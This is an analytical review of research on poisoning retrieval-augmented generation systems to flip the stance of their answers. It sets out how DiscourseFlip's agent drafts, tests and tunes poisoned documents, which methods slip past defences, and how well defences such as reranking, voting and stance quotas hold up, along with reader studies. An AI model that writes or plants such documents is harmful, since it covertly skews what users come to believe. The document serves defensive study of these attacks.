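An attacker with three drafts can check every pair, but the number of combinations grows so quickly that no known method finds the best choice efficiently in large cases. Repeatedly adding the document that covers the most new questions is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible coverage, but only if the attacker knows which questions each document covers, which a black-box attacker has to guess.

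The formula also treats each document as covering its questions alone, whereas the generator receives five passages together. Two poisoned documents might move an answer that neither would move by itself. But the formula rewards documents for covering different questions, so the generator tends to get only one poisoned document at a time.

### Stabilise, expand and consolidate

DiscourseFlip first discards the questions whose answers already favour the target. It then builds a graph of the remaining questions, linking two if searches for them return overlapping documents or if a language model identifies a causal or logical connection between them. It estimates how central each question is and divides the graph into small groups of closely related questions.

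An AI agent, a language model that works in repeated steps, then writes the ten documents one at a time. For each document, it starts with the most central group that no earlier document has covered and works through three phases.

- To stabilise the draft, the agent gives it to a small stand-in model along with each question in the group. A judge model checks whether the answers take the target side, and the agent revises the draft until the most important ones do.
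- To expand it, the agent tries to work in a neighbouring group. If the important answers still pass, the group stays and the agent stabilises the draft again. If they don't, the agent goes back to the previous version.
- To consolidate it, once the draft has used up its limit of 500 tokens, the agent spends up to 100 tokens on changes that make the retriever more likely to return it.

During these checks, the stand-in model receives only the draft. In the real system, the draft is one of five passages, so passing the check is easier than shifting the stance of an actual answer.

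An ablation on political topics suggests why the attack needs both kinds of link. When Gong and colleagues formed the groups by similarity alone, ignoring the graph's larger structure, the retriever returned a poisoned document for 41% of questions instead of 33%, but the answers shifted less in stance. Grouping similar search terms helps a document rank, but the resulting text is apparently a less coherent argument.

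The ablation's coverage figures are hard to use, however. The full attack's coverage is 52.6% in the ablation but 27.7% in the main results for political topics, even though the retrieval rate is the same in both. This may be because the ablation counts only the questions left after the initial filtering.

*DiscourseFlip* describes its documents as drawing on real evidence but does not check their accuracy. The editing steps also push the text towards absolute claims. A claim that one thing always causes another is often false even when a weaker version would be true, so fact-checking may work better on these documents than on the carefully sourced ones that Yang and colleagues used.

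### How far the answers moved

The table shows results for both target stances, with "for" before the slash and "against" after it. Coverage is the share of questions whose answers moved towards the target stance.

| Retriever | Questions with a poisoned document in the top five | Coverage, Llama 3.1 8B | Coverage, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | 44% / 39% | 27% / 33% | 27% / 30% |
| DPR | 23% / 21% | 14% / 17% | 15% / 18% |
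| Qwen-Embedding | 16% / 13% | 12% / 14% | 14% / 14% |

Around 5% of answers count as moved even when an attack gets almost no poisoned documents into the input. Subtracting this noise leaves coverage of roughly 21% to 28% with BGE, but only about 8% or 9% with Qwen-Embedding. For Qwen-Embedding, the adjusted figure describes the result better than the 12% to 14% in the table. The attack still works against Qwen-Embedding, the stronger retriever, where none of the three rival attacks in the same test had any clear effect.

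Most of the difference between retrievers comes from how often they return a poisoned document. Once a poisoned document is in the top five, the answer's stance shifts about 40% to 70% of the time, after subtracting noise. That is a large effect for one passage in five, probably because many of the others are descriptive web pages that take no side, which would leave the poisoned passage as the only one arguing for a position.

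The newest of the three retrievers, Qwen-Embedding (2025), resisted the attack best, but the oldest, DPR (2020), resisted it better than BGE (2023). How closely a retriever resembles the attacker's public ranking model may matter as much as its age.

Gong and colleagues give ASV in per cent without making clear whether 100% is the full distance from "against" to "for" or one step on the scale from 0 to 2. One step is far more likely. For entertainment topics with the target "against", they report coverage of 36.33% and an ASV of 36.24%, which fits answers that moved about one step each. If 100% were the full distance, nearly every answer that moved would have had to switch sides completely, with almost none moving the other way.

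On that reading, with BGE, Llama's answers moved by an average of 0.17 steps when the target was "for" and 0.26 steps when it was "against". With Qwen-Embedding, the average was between 0.06 and 0.08 steps for both generators. These averages include the many questions for which the retriever returned no poisoned document.

The result for BGE, Qwen3 and the target "for" looks odd, because 27% of answers moved towards the target but the average movement was only 0.07 steps. For every 100 questions, other answers must have moved a total of at least 19 steps away from the target. The attack may have backfired on many questions, but a misprint seems more likely, because the same generator's answers moved slightly further on average with Qwen-Embedding, where the attack reached about a third as many questions.

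### Small models with their refusals removed

*DiscourseFlip* describes both generators as ordinary instruction-tuned models in its account of the experiments, and only its reference list identifies them as "abliterated" copies, which are modified to suppress refusals. This probably matters little for questions about basketball players or share prices, which chatbots rarely refuse. It may matter more for political questions, since a model altered this way might also hedge less.

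The instruction to treat the documents as absolute truth seems a more serious problem. With this instruction and small models, the experiment tests how many questions ten documents can affect when the generator accepts whatever documents it is given. A stronger model with ordinary instructions might change the stance of its answers less often when its input includes a poisoned document.

The rival attacks were also at a disadvantage. Topic-FlipRAG works by fitting a document to related questions, but for this comparison Gong and colleagues divided each network into ten random groups, so a group might combine Microsoft's shares with several unrelated subjects. The adapted *PoisonedRAG* put the root question at the start of every document, which doesn't help with questions about anything else. Grouping related questions before running Topic-FlipRAG would show how much of DiscourseFlip's lead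 comes from the grouping and how much from the agent's writing.

### Wider topics don't need harder persuasion

DiscourseFlip's coverage was highest on sports and much lower on politics. Gong and colleagues attribute this to the smaller corpus and narrower focus of the sports topics. But the sports topics also had about half as many questions for the same ten documents. The table gives the number of answers that moved per topic, with BGE, Llama 3.1 and the target "against".

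| Domain | Questions per topic | Coverage | Answers moved per topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 197 | 28% | 55 |
| Society | 145 | 26% | 38 |
| Entertainment | 131 | 36% | 48 |
| Sports | 104 | 47% | 49 |

Politics moves from near the bottom to the top when domains are ranked by the number of answers moved instead of by coverage. With the target "for", the attacks moved between about 33 and 44 answers in every domain. Ten documents thus seem able to move a few dozen answers on almost any subject, and coverage is low on political topics mainly because they have more questions to cover.

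Adding more poisoned documents strengthens the attack, with diminishing returns. Average movement was 0.14 steps with 5 documents, 0.25 with 15 and 0.29 with 20, so going from 5 to 20 roughly halved the effect per document. When the system retrieved nine passages instead of one, the share of questions with a poisoned document in the generator's input rose from 17% to 42%. But average movement peaked at seven passages and then fell, presumably because the additional genuine passages diluted the poisoned ones.

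### The cost per question

Gong and colleagues report that DiscourseFlip needs 6.8 poisoned documents for every 100 questions affected, compared with 23.8 for Topic-FlipRAG and 500 for FlippedRAG. The 6.8 is ten documents divided by 146 questions, which include every question the attacker targeted, whether or not the answer shifted. The table recalculates the figures using only the questions whose answers shifted, with Llama 3.1 as the generator. The ranges cover the two target stances, and the Topic-FlipRAG row uses the higher of the paper's two sets of coverage figures.

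| Attack and retriever | Documents per 100 questions targeted | Per 100 answers moved | Per 100 moved, after subtracting noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscourseFlip, BGE | 6.8 | 21–25 | 25–30 |
| DiscourseFlip, DPR | 6.8 | 40–49 | 55–72 |
| DiscourseFlip, Qwen-Embedding | 6.8 | 50–57 | 78–90 |
| Topic-FlipRAG, BGE | 6.8 | 34–52 | 44–78 |

The last column is rough because it assumes that the noise is the same for every retriever, but its estimates of the documents needed are still 4 to 13 times the advertised number. Against Qwen-Embedding, the attacker needs nearly one document per answer moved. That is far fewer than five documents for a single question, which won't always move the answer, but far more than 6.8 documents per 100.

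The number of documents doesn't capture all the effort an attack takes. FlippedRAG adds about 15 tokens to an existing page, whereas DiscourseFlip needs a new text of up to 600 tokens and an agent that tests and rewrites it many times. The calculation also gives a question that thousands of people ask every day the same weight as one that nobody asks. If most people ask about the root topic directly, an attacker may do better to aim all ten documents at it.

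### Whether neighbouring answers move opinion on the root topic

The attacker's stated aim is to change the system's opinion of the root topic, but Gong and colleagues measure the share of answers across the whole network that change. The 40 root questions are less than 1% of the total, and the paper gives no separate result for them. In theory, coverage could be 30% without any root answer changing.

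When the researchers told the system to stay neutral on the root topic, DiscourseFlip kept about 60% of its coverage and 45% of its average movement. This makes the attack hard to contain, but it also means that much of its measured success comes from answers about other topics.

How much those answers matter depends on how their topics are connected to the root topic. If the root topic is a president, an answer that praises or criticises one of the president's laws is fairly directly relevant. The link between Microsoft's shares and an AI bubble is looser, and its direction is easy to get wrong. An answer that advises against buying the shares is "against" on its own question but supports the view that there is a bubble.

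A reader also has to see enough of the altered answers. If someone asks four questions drawn at random from the network, and each answer has the same independent chance of being altered, a 28% chance per answer (the best result with BGE after subtracting noise) gives a $1-0.72^4$, or about 73%, chance of seeing at least one altered answer. At 8%, as with Qwen-Embedding, the chance is $1-0.92^4$, or about 28%, so most readers would see none. People who follow one line of questions may see more altered answers, or none, because a poisoned document covers a cluster of related subjects.

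Even then, several slightly pessimistic answers about technology companies may not convince readers that there is a bubble. Reporting the answers on the root topic separately would at least show whether the system's stance on it had changed, but counting answers cannot show whether readers draw the wider conclusion.

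## Tests of defences

Operators can defend a system by filtering the corpus, rewording the question, changing the ranking, combining answers from separate documents, or restricting what the generator writes. The researchers who designed the attacks ran most of the tests so far. They had more reason to look for weaknesses in each defence than to tune it, so their results may understate what a determined operator could achieve. Wu and Saxena, and Yang and colleagues, each tested a defence of their own, so their results may instead overstate how well it works.

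### Filtering the corpus

Search engines have long used spam scores, which rise when a page repeats a term far more often than other pages do. A related measure, keyword density, is the share of a document's words that also appear in the question. Chen and colleagues applied both measures to documents from two attacks. PoisonedRAG puts the whole question into a document, while FlippedRAG adds a short, more natural passage.

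| Measure | PoisonedRAG | FlippedRAG | Clean documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as spam, threshold 0.2 | 98% | 25% | 7% |
| Flagged as spam, threshold 0.15 | 99% | 52% | 22% |
| Keyword density, whole document | 18.4% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| Highest density in a window of 20 words | 52.9% | 13.2% | 10.0% |

The filters easily catch PoisonedRAG. At the 0.2 threshold, the spam filter flagged FlippedRAG's documents more than three times as often as clean ones, although Chen and colleagues describe the two groups' scores as barely different. False alarms are the bigger problem. If 7.2% of 500,000 clean documents exceeded the threshold, the filter would delete 36,000 of them to catch two or three out of every ten poisoned documents.

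Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so it is high for jumbled words and low for predictable prose. In Chen and colleagues' test, FlippedRAG's documents had about the same perplexity as clean ones, while PoisonedRAG's had unusually low perplexity, probably because a language model had written them. Gong and colleagues repeated the test for *DiscourseFlip* with a newer scoring model and a corpus of web pages. In their test, the perplexity of PoisonedRAG's documents also overlapped with that of clean ones, and only Unic-RAG, an attack that hides instructions in documents, stood out. An operator who deleted every page with unusually low perplexity would also lose many legitimate pages that a language model had helped to write.

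These filters check for traces of tampering, which a plain one-sided article may not have. A filter for near-duplicates would have removed six of the 1,478 human-written documents in Yang and colleagues' study and none of the injected ones. The injected articles varied much less in length than the human-written ones, so a filter could have used length in this experiment, but an attacker could easily vary it.

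### Rewording the question

An attacker who tunes a document to one wording of a question may lose the advantage if the system searches with another. Chen and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each question without using its original words, and passed the paraphrase to the retriever. FlippedRAG's OMSR fell from 63.3% to 40.0%, and its ASV from 0.70 to 0.43.

With paraphrasing, FlippedRAG shifted answers on 12 of the 30 topics, down from 19, or from only 16 if the paper's lower figure for the undefended attack is right. PoisonedRAG fell from 17 topics to 13. One-sided passages that nobody had tuned for a retriever fell from 12 to 6, perhaps because the language model that wrote them had echoed the question's wording. Paraphrasing therefore seems to help against several kinds of attack, but the share of answers that shift under FlippedRAG is still well above the 7% to 10% that shift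 without any attack.

Paraphrasing helps less against DiscourseFlip, which writes each document to target many questions. In Gong and colleagues' test, the share of questions for which the retriever returned a poisoned document fell from 33% to 29%, and ASV fell from 19.1% to 14.6%. The ASV figures are probably percentages of one step on the stance scale.

An operator can also screen users' requests. Chen and colleagues had used requests to extract passages for training their surrogate. GPT-4 flagged 90% of these requests, and a commercial filter called Lakera Guard flagged all of them. After minor rewording, the rates fell to 10% and 0%. Many attackers don't need to extract passages this way, so even a perfect screen wouldn't stop them.

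### Changing how documents rank

Random masking hides a random share of the words when the system computes embeddings and averages the results over several masked copies. If a document ranks highly only because of a few chosen words, some copies will lack them and its rank should fall. Chen and colleagues found that masking weakened attacks only when it hid more than about half of the words, which can also worsen ordinary search results. Gong and colleagues used three masked copies and found that masking weakened the older attacks but had little effect on DiscourseFlip, which spreads its argument throughout each document.

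GRADA, a reranking method from 2025, retrieves about twice as many documents as the generator needs, measures how similar they are to one another, and demotes any that closely match the question but have little in common with the rest. Gong and colleagues tested it against four attacks.

| Attack | Questions with a poisoned document, before and after GRADA | ASV, before and after GRADA |
|---|---|---|
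| PoisonedRAG | 20.3% → 16.8% | 11.1% → 8.1% |
| Topic-FlipRAG | 35.9% → 25.0% | 16.7% → 15.2% |
| Unic-RAG | 16.4% → 6.8% | 7.3% → 5.7% |
| DiscourseFlip | 62.6% → 41.2% | 42.6% → 30.7% |

GRADA removed just over a quarter of DiscourseFlip's effect. The undefended figures are far higher than in the paper's main results, where ASV was at most 26%, so this test probably used an easier set of questions. The proportional drop is more informative than the levels. GRADA worked best at keeping out Unic-RAG's documents, which have little in common with genuine articles, whereas a one-sided article on vegetarianism has much in common with other articles on the subject, including opposing ones.

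Another approach is to choose documents that differ from one another. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), an older search method, picks documents one at a time. If $S$ is the set it has already picked and $q$ is the question, it next picks the document $d$ with the highest value of

$$\lambda\,\text{Sim}(d,q)-(1-\lambda)\max_{d_j\in S}\text{Sim}(d,d_j)$$

The first term rewards relevance, the second penalises similarity to a document already picked, and $\lambda$ sets the balance, usually at 0.5. At that setting, a candidate with a similarity of 0.82 to the question and 0.90 to a document already picked scores $0.41-0.45=-0.04$. Another candidate, with a similarity of 0.78 to the question and 0.60 to the closest document already picked, scores $0.39-0.30=0.09$, so MMR picks it despite its lower relevance.

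Wu and Saxena tested MMR and two related methods against their own attack. With five or ten injected passages per question, about a fifth of the retrieved passages still came from the attacker, compared with nearly all in the worst case without a defence. However, MMR under attack returned 47% to 65% fewer of the relevant genuine pages than an ordinary retriever does without an attack. Documents with little text in common can also take the same side, as do articles that favour vegetarianism because of cattle emissions, animal suffering or the price of beans.

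Wu and Saxena's own defence, BiasDef, uses the polarization score, which places a passage along the main line of disagreement on a question. Their attack produces passages that are both unusually relevant and unusually slanted. BiasDef therefore looks for a relevance threshold $t$ at which the passages above it have the most different slants from those below:

$$\hat t=\underset{t}{\arg\max}\ \text{KL}\big(q_L(\cdot\,;t)\,\|\,q_R(\cdot\,;t)\big)$$

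$q_L$ and $q_R$ are the distributions of polarization scores among the passages below and above the relevance threshold. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different two distributions are. Suppose twelve passages have relevance below 0.80 and polarization scores scattered from −0.4 to +0.5, while eight have relevance above 0.80 and polarization scores close to +0.5. BiasDef would set the threshold near 0.80, discard the eight passages above it, and return the most relevant of the twelve below.

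BiasDef reduced the shift in answers by a factor of 2.5 to 8.6, depending on the model and dataset. It kept every injected passage out of the top five for more than 70% of questions and added about half a second per question. Wu and Saxena prove that the threshold perfectly separates injected passages from genuine ones if every injected passage is more relevant than every genuine one, and that errors can increase as the two groups overlap in relevance.

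Wu and Saxena used the polarization score both to filter passages and to measure the shift, so the test is less independent than it looks. BiasDef also always sets a threshold, so it discards highly relevant passages even when there has been no attack. On a clean corpus, this reduced the share of relevant pages retrieved from 0.64 to 0.56. The loss could be worse on a question with a clear answer. For example, if the most relevant pages on a vaccine's safety come from health agencies that all agree, BiasDef could discard them because they resemble a coordinated attack.

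### Voting across documents

RobustRAG, a defence from 2024, has the language model answer the question separately from each retrieved document. It extracts keywords from these answers, keeps those that occur often enough, and has the model write a final answer from them. Chen and colleagues say this limits the success rate of attacks on factual questions to about 5%. In their own test with RobustRAG in place, FlippedRAG had an OMSR of 40.0% when the target stance was "for" and 46.7% when it was "against".

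Voting works on facts because a planted answer usually depends on one wrong name or number. If four documents name a company's real chief executive and one names somebody else, the wrong name gets one vote and is discarded. An opinion has no single wrong word for voting to remove. Suppose a system retrieves three articles on vegetarianism, two of them poisoned. The answers based on the poisoned articles both mention "cruelty", "emissions" and "heart disease", while the third answer mentions "iron" and "vitamin deficiency". All five terms are legitimate, but the last two get only one vote each, so voting removes the only arguments against vegetarianism.

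Voting defences also require most of the retrieved documents to be genuine. FlippedRAG tries to fill all three places, and two are enough to give the attacker a majority. Gong and colleagues left voting defences out of their tests for a similar reason, arguing that such defences favour majority evidence and so amplify polarisation.

RobustRAG did cut FlippedRAG's net shift (ASV) by more than half, from 0.70 to 0.27 for one target and 0.30 for the other. The comparison with 5% also exaggerates the difference between facts and opinions, because success on facts requires a specific false answer, while OMSR counts any step towards the target, including random ones.

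### Restricting the answer

A system can also rewrite each retrieved document in neutral language before the generator reads it. Gong and colleagues found that this almost completely stopped Unic-RAG by removing its hidden instructions, but it barely weakened the other attacks. Neutral rewriting can remove loaded adjectives from an article that covers only the costs of an immigration plan, but the article will still cover only the costs.

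Operators can instead instruct the generator to stay neutral on a named sensitive topic. In Gong and colleagues' test, this greatly reduced the effect of most attacks, but DiscourseFlip kept about 60% of its coverage and 45% of its ASV because many of its questions concern neighbouring subjects that don't trigger the rule. If coverage fell from 30% to 18%, for example, subtracting about 5 points of noise from both figures would lower the share kept from 60% to about half.

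An operator could extend the rule to related subjects, but a rule that broad would also stop the system from answering many ordinary questions directly.

### A quota for each side

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues tested stance-balancing middleware as a defence. This three-part program runs between the retriever and the generator, and doesn't try to identify poisoned documents.

- A classifier labels each of the 20 highest-ranked documents as for, against or neutral on the question.
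- A quota rule selects two documents for, two against and one neutral, taking the highest-ranked of each kind.
- An additional instruction warns the generator that the documents may be unbalanced. It asks the generator to weigh the strongest evidence on each side and, if the question is genuinely contested, to reflect the disagreement.

If the first 20 documents don't fill the quota, the program searches for the missing kinds down to rank 50. If it still has fewer than five documents, it adds the highest-ranked remaining documents, whatever their stance, until it has five.

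The study applied all of these steps to one of its questions, whether it is wise to sell birth control over the counter. The corpus contained injected documents in favour.

| Stage | For | Against | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 candidates | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Selected from the 20 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| After searching ranks 21 to 50 for a neutral document | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| After filling the last place by rank | 3 | 2 | 0 |

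The classifier labelled all five selected documents correctly, and all five were genuine. Without the middleware, one of the five would have been an injected document. Removing it didn't change the answer's stance, which was in favour both times. That isn't necessarily a failure, because three genuine documents were in favour and two were against.

### How much skew remains

Yang and colleagues tested the parts separately and together at the two highest doses, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the generator. The table gives the stance scores, on the scale from −1 to +1.

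| Injected documents | No defence | Instruction only | Quota only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For, 14.4% | +0.297 | +0.167 | +0.053 | −0.005 |
| For, 18.9% | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| Against, 14.4% | −0.234 | −0.215 | +0.048 | −0.034 |
| Against, 18.9% | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

Most of the protection comes from the quota. An instruction to be even-handed can't supply arguments that the generator never received, and it did particularly little to counter documents on the "against" side.

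Across all four doses and both directions, the complete defence reduced the score's distance from 0 by 0.106 to 0.350. At the lowest dose, the reductions could easily be due to chance (adjusted p = 0.18), partly because there was less skew to remove. The other six reductions are well supported. With the defence, all eight confidence intervals included 0.

The gap between the two directions almost disappeared, so the attacker's choice of side hardly mattered. At the highest dose, the gap fell from 0.698 to 0.005 for Claude, and from 0.41–0.81 to 0.02–0.10 for the four other generators.

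When the injected documents were in favour, these four models still leaned slightly towards "for", with scores of +0.045 to +0.063. Three of the four confidence intervals excluded 0. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models' own leanings, the judge model's scoring or differences in style between the two sets of documents might explain this lean.

These scores are probably near 0 because most answers took no side, not because opposing answers cancelled out. The confidence intervals for these four models are narrow enough to suggest that fewer than a quarter of their answers still took a side. Taking no side may be suitable for a question about abortion, but it would be a poor result for a question with a well-supported answer.

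When Yang and colleagues left out the additional instruction, the quota also did better than other ways of choosing five documents. At the highest dose, random selection from the 20 candidates gave scores of +0.330 when the injected documents were in favour and −0.234 when they were against. The scores were +0.197 and −0.148 with MMR, and +0.153 and +0.038 with the quota. The quota's advantage over MMR is clear only when the injected documents were against.

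In the "against" corpus, MMR let through slightly fewer injected documents than the quota did (0.90 per question compared with 0.99). Its answers were still more skewed, apparently because it did not guarantee documents from the other side. An operator can therefore reduce the effect of an attack without filtering out the attacker's documents, provided the generator also receives good opposing ones.

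### Wrong labels and missing sides

The quota depends on the classifier, a small language model that Yang and colleagues trained on 1,898 documents and a paraphrase of each. They tested it only on topics absent from its training data, and it labelled 90.5% of the injected documents correctly. It rarely failed to recognise neutral documents. Most of its mistakes confused "for" with "against", the most harmful kind for a quota.

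On the question about electronic voting machines, the 20 candidates included eight documents for the machines, seven against and five neutral. These were enough to fill the quota, but the classifier mislabelled two supporting documents as opposing, and they took both places reserved for opposing documents. The generator therefore received four supporting documents, all injected, and none against. Without the defence, it would have received three injected documents.

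For 30% of questions in the "for" corpus and 23% in the "against" corpus, at least one of the five selected documents had the wrong label. The complete defence still left little skew in the attacker's direction on these questions (+0.03 and +0.08, compared with +0.02 and −0.05 for questions without such errors). The groups are small and contain different questions, so this is only modest evidence that wrong labels do little harm on average.

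The program failed to fill the quota in only 10 of 420 cases, all on two topics without enough neutral documents. The test corpus combined ProCon's arguments on both sides with 420 neutral Wikipedia documents, so a real corpus would probably cause more failures. A company's collection of product reviews may contain hardly any neutral articles, and the published documents on a new local controversy may present only one side.

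The tests also didn't include an attacker who knows about the quota. The rule counts documents but doesn't measure the quality of their arguments, so two strong articles for a policy and two weak ones against it would satisfy it.

### Answer quality and cost

Yang and colleagues also used a corpus without injected documents to check whether the middleware makes ordinary answers worse. GPT-5.4 rated the answers on a five-point scale and was not told which system had produced them.

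| Quality | Without middleware | With middleware |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4.72 | 4.88 |
| Support from sources | 4.81 | 4.79 |
| Accuracy | 4.79 | 4.76 |
| Coverage of arguments | 4.00 | 4.51 |

Two people who rated 50 pairs of answers also rated the middleware's coverage higher, by 0.35 and 0.43 points. This improvement is to be expected, because the system deliberately retrieves both sides. The raters judged accuracy against the retrieved documents, so these scores wouldn't reveal an answer that gave a weak position too much credit. Yang and colleagues did not measure answer quality under attack.

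The middleware requires little computation. Labelling 20 documents took 89 milliseconds on a graphics processor, about 1.5% of the time Claude took to write an answer, and just under a second on an ordinary processor. Labelling all 50 took 0.34 seconds on the graphics processor and 3.8 seconds on the ordinary one. The middleware makes no extra calls to a large language model, whereas RobustRAG makes one for each document.

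### The false-balance objection

Equal numbers of documents are fair only if both sides deserve roughly equal space. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a classification of bias in news reporting, defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible despite a clear consensus or evidence favouring one of them. It traces the problem to journalists who apply the principle of hearing both sides, which is sound for opinions, to verifiable facts. It also cites research from 2020 in which false claims swayed audiences even when a fact-check accompanied them.

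Much of public health is lopsided in this way. One of Wu and Saxena's examples is the question "Is the HPV vaccine safe for adolescents?" The unmanipulated answer describes a safety record established by extensive trials and monitoring. The manipulated answer calls the vaccine generally safe but adds that some experts have concerns about fatigue and long-term effects. A quota could produce much the same answer without an attack, because it requires two documents from the opposing side.

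The quota rule could even help an attacker. Suppose the retriever ranks 50 pages on whether the vaccine is safe. Of these, 46 support its safety, two are neutral, and two, planted at ranks 31 and 44, call it dangerous. An ordinary system with five places would not use the planted pages. The quota rule would search down to rank 50, find both and give them two of the five places. Without the quota, the attacker would have to outrank dozens of genuine pages to get the same result.

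Yang and colleagues study only questions with no widely accepted answer, and the objection doesn't undermine their results on those. But the middleware has no component that checks whether a question has a widely accepted answer. The additional instruction leaves that check to the generator, after the quota has selected the documents.

A defence can avoid false balance by aiming for the mix of views that the system would have retrieved without the attack. Wu and Saxena define bias as movement away from that mix, so a defender doesn't have to decide what a neutral answer would be. On the vaccine question, success would mean keeping the original, lopsided answer. But the original mix is hard to know, and BiasDef has to infer it from patterns that genuine agreement can also produce. An older copy of the corpus might be a better guide on long-running subjects, but not on a new product or last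 week's election news.

### Weighting sources by reliability

Another defence gives reliable sources more influence, so that a health agency counts for more than an anonymous blog. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for systems that search the web. The method answers the question separately from each of ten documents, uses a small model to check every pair of answers for contradictions, and keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked documents, on the assumption that search engines rank reliable pages higher.

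This worked very well on factual questions and biographies. A hidden instruction in the lowest-ranked of ten documents lowered the quality score of GPT-4o-mini's biographies from 81 to 10 out of 100 without a defence, but only from 80 to 79 with this one. Shen and colleagues also prove that the method will almost certainly exclude every corrupted document if there are enough documents, at most a fifth are corrupted, and the contradiction checker makes few enough mistakes.

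On a contested question, the same rule could remove an entire side. Of the 20 candidates on electronic voting, eight are in favour, seven against and five neutral. If every document in favour contradicts every document against, and the neutral ones contradict none, the largest consistent set is the eight in favour and the five neutral, so the rule removes all seven opposing documents. If one document in favour were replaced by one against, the rule would instead remove every document in favour. Shen and colleagues did not design or test the method for such questions, and answers based on one-sided documents might be too hedged to contradict each other as assumed here.

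For larger collections, their method repeatedly samples a few documents at a time, choosing reliable ones more often. In the tests, each document's weight was 0.9 times that of the one ranked above it, so the first of 50 was about 175 times as likely to be drawn as the last. This weighting makes sense when the ranking comes from a search engine developed over many years to resist spam. It would backfire in a system that ranks by embedding similarity alone, because FlippedRAG gives its documents a high rank.

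Shen and colleagues' method also accepts external reliability scores, such as citation counts or the number of links to a page. These would be harder to manipulate through a document's text. They would suit the vaccine question better than the abortion question, where a source's reliability on facts doesn't determine which values should prevail.

### Reporting the state of expert opinion

A system could also tell the reader how opinion is divided instead of giving each side equal space. On the HPV vaccine, it could say that health agencies consider the vaccine safe based on large trials, and then describe what a few critics dispute. This is compatible with *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, since an answer can represent a minority view and still make clear that it is one.

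The system would need trustworthy information about what experts think, and five retrieved documents are a poor sample. An attacker who can plant articles against a vaccine can also plant articles claiming that experts are divided. Operators could reduce this risk by keeping systematic reviews and statements from professional bodies in a separate collection that the public can't edit. They would then have to decide which bodies to include, and that choice is controversial on some subjects.

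The generator's training may help it resist steering. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that language models did not drift towards false balance when a user sounded sceptical about climate change, vaccines or evolution. But it did not test how the models respond to one-sided documents. Telling the generator to use only the retrieved documents, as Yang and colleagues' system did, also stops it from supplying a consensus that the documents leave out.

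### Limiting quotas to questions of value

*The Table of Media Bias Elements* distinguishes facts from opinions, which suggests using quotas only where disagreement is mainly about values. For example, "Is the HPV vaccine safe?" would get an answer based on the weight of evidence, while a quota would apply to "Should parents be free to refuse it?"

Many public questions combine questions of fact and value. Whether schools should require the vaccine depends partly on its safety and effectiveness and partly on how much authority the state should have over parents. A system could split the question, answer the factual parts from the strongest evidence, and balance the documents only on the part about authority. It would then need to classify questions as well as documents. If it treated the vaccine's safety as a question of values, it would invite the false balance described above. Treating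 parental authority as a question of fact would let whoever supplied the most documents sway the answer.

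## User studies with poisoned answers

The tests of attacks and defences all measure what a system writes, but a slanted answer matters mainly if it changes what someone thinks. A reader may skim it, distrust it or already hold a firm view. The Wuhan researchers who designed most of the attacks also ran small studies of readers. In three of these, people used a question-answering service with a clean or a poisoned corpus and then rated their opinions. An earlier study, by Chen, Liu and Liu, used reranked search results instead of written answers.

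| Study | People | Topics | Exchanges per topic | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, search results | 10, in two groups of 5 | Two news stories | None | Credibility from 1 to 9, afterwards only |
| Chen and colleagues, *FlippedRAG* | 54, in two groups of 27 | Genetically modified organisms, corporate income tax, medical aid in dying | Not reported | Opinion from 1 to 7, afterwards only |
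| Gong and colleagues, *Topic-FlipRAG* | 54 students, in two groups of 27 | Vegetarianism, colonising space | 3 | Opinion on 7 points, afterwards only |
| Gong and colleagues, *DiscourseFlip* | 81 students, in three groups | Joe Biden, LeBron James | 4 | Opinion on 7 points, before and after, in two of the groups |

The search study is too small to be conclusive. On one story, the two groups' ratings differ by only three points in total, which could be due to a single participant who rated generously. On the other, they differ by 17 points, which is harder to dismiss. But participants rated how credible a news story was, and someone can find a story credible without taking its side on a wider controversy.

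### Three topics and a 20% difference

For *FlippedRAG*, Chen and colleagues built a simple question-answering service and poisoned documents on three topics. One group of 27 participants used the service before the poisoning, and another group used it afterwards. Participants then rated each topic from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly for). They didn't know the purpose of the study and couldn't talk to one another.

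The paper gives means and standard deviations, from which a reader can work out how precise the results are. With $n$ people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference between two means $M_1$ and $M_2$ is

$$(M_1-M_2)\ \pm\ 2.01\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{n}}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations, and 2.01 is the multiplier for two groups of 27. On genetically modified organisms, the means were 5.55 and 4.88 and the standard deviations 1.05 and 1.25, so the difference is 0.67 ± 0.63. Dividing a difference by the typical spread of ratings gives the standardised difference,

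$$d=\frac{M_1-M_2}{\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_2^2)/2}}$$

which makes topics with different spreads comparable. The table gives all differences in the attacker's direction.

| Topic and target | Clean | Poisoned | Difference | 95% interval | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified organisms, for | 4.88 | 5.55 | 0.67 | 0.04 to 1.30 | 0.58 |
| Corporate income tax, against | 3.59 | 2.70 | 0.89 | 0.22 to 1.56 | 0.73 |
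| Medical aid in dying, against | 4.70 | 2.66 | 2.04 | 1.08 to 3.00 | 1.16 |

If ratings follow a bell curve, a standardised difference of 0.58 means a random person from the poisoned group is closer to the attacker's side than a random person from the clean group about 66% of the time. This figure would be 50% if the attack had no effect, and it is about 70% and 79% for the other two topics. The two groups ended up on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint only on medical aid in dying.

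Chen and colleagues report that all three differences are statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, and the intervals are consistent with this. But running three tests makes a false positive more likely. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by the number of tests and so requires a p-value below 0.017. The result on genetically modified organisms (about 0.038) misses that threshold but passes Holm's correction, which is less strict about the weakest result when the others are strong. The results on corporate tax (about 0.01) and medical aid in dying (below 0.001) pass both corrections.

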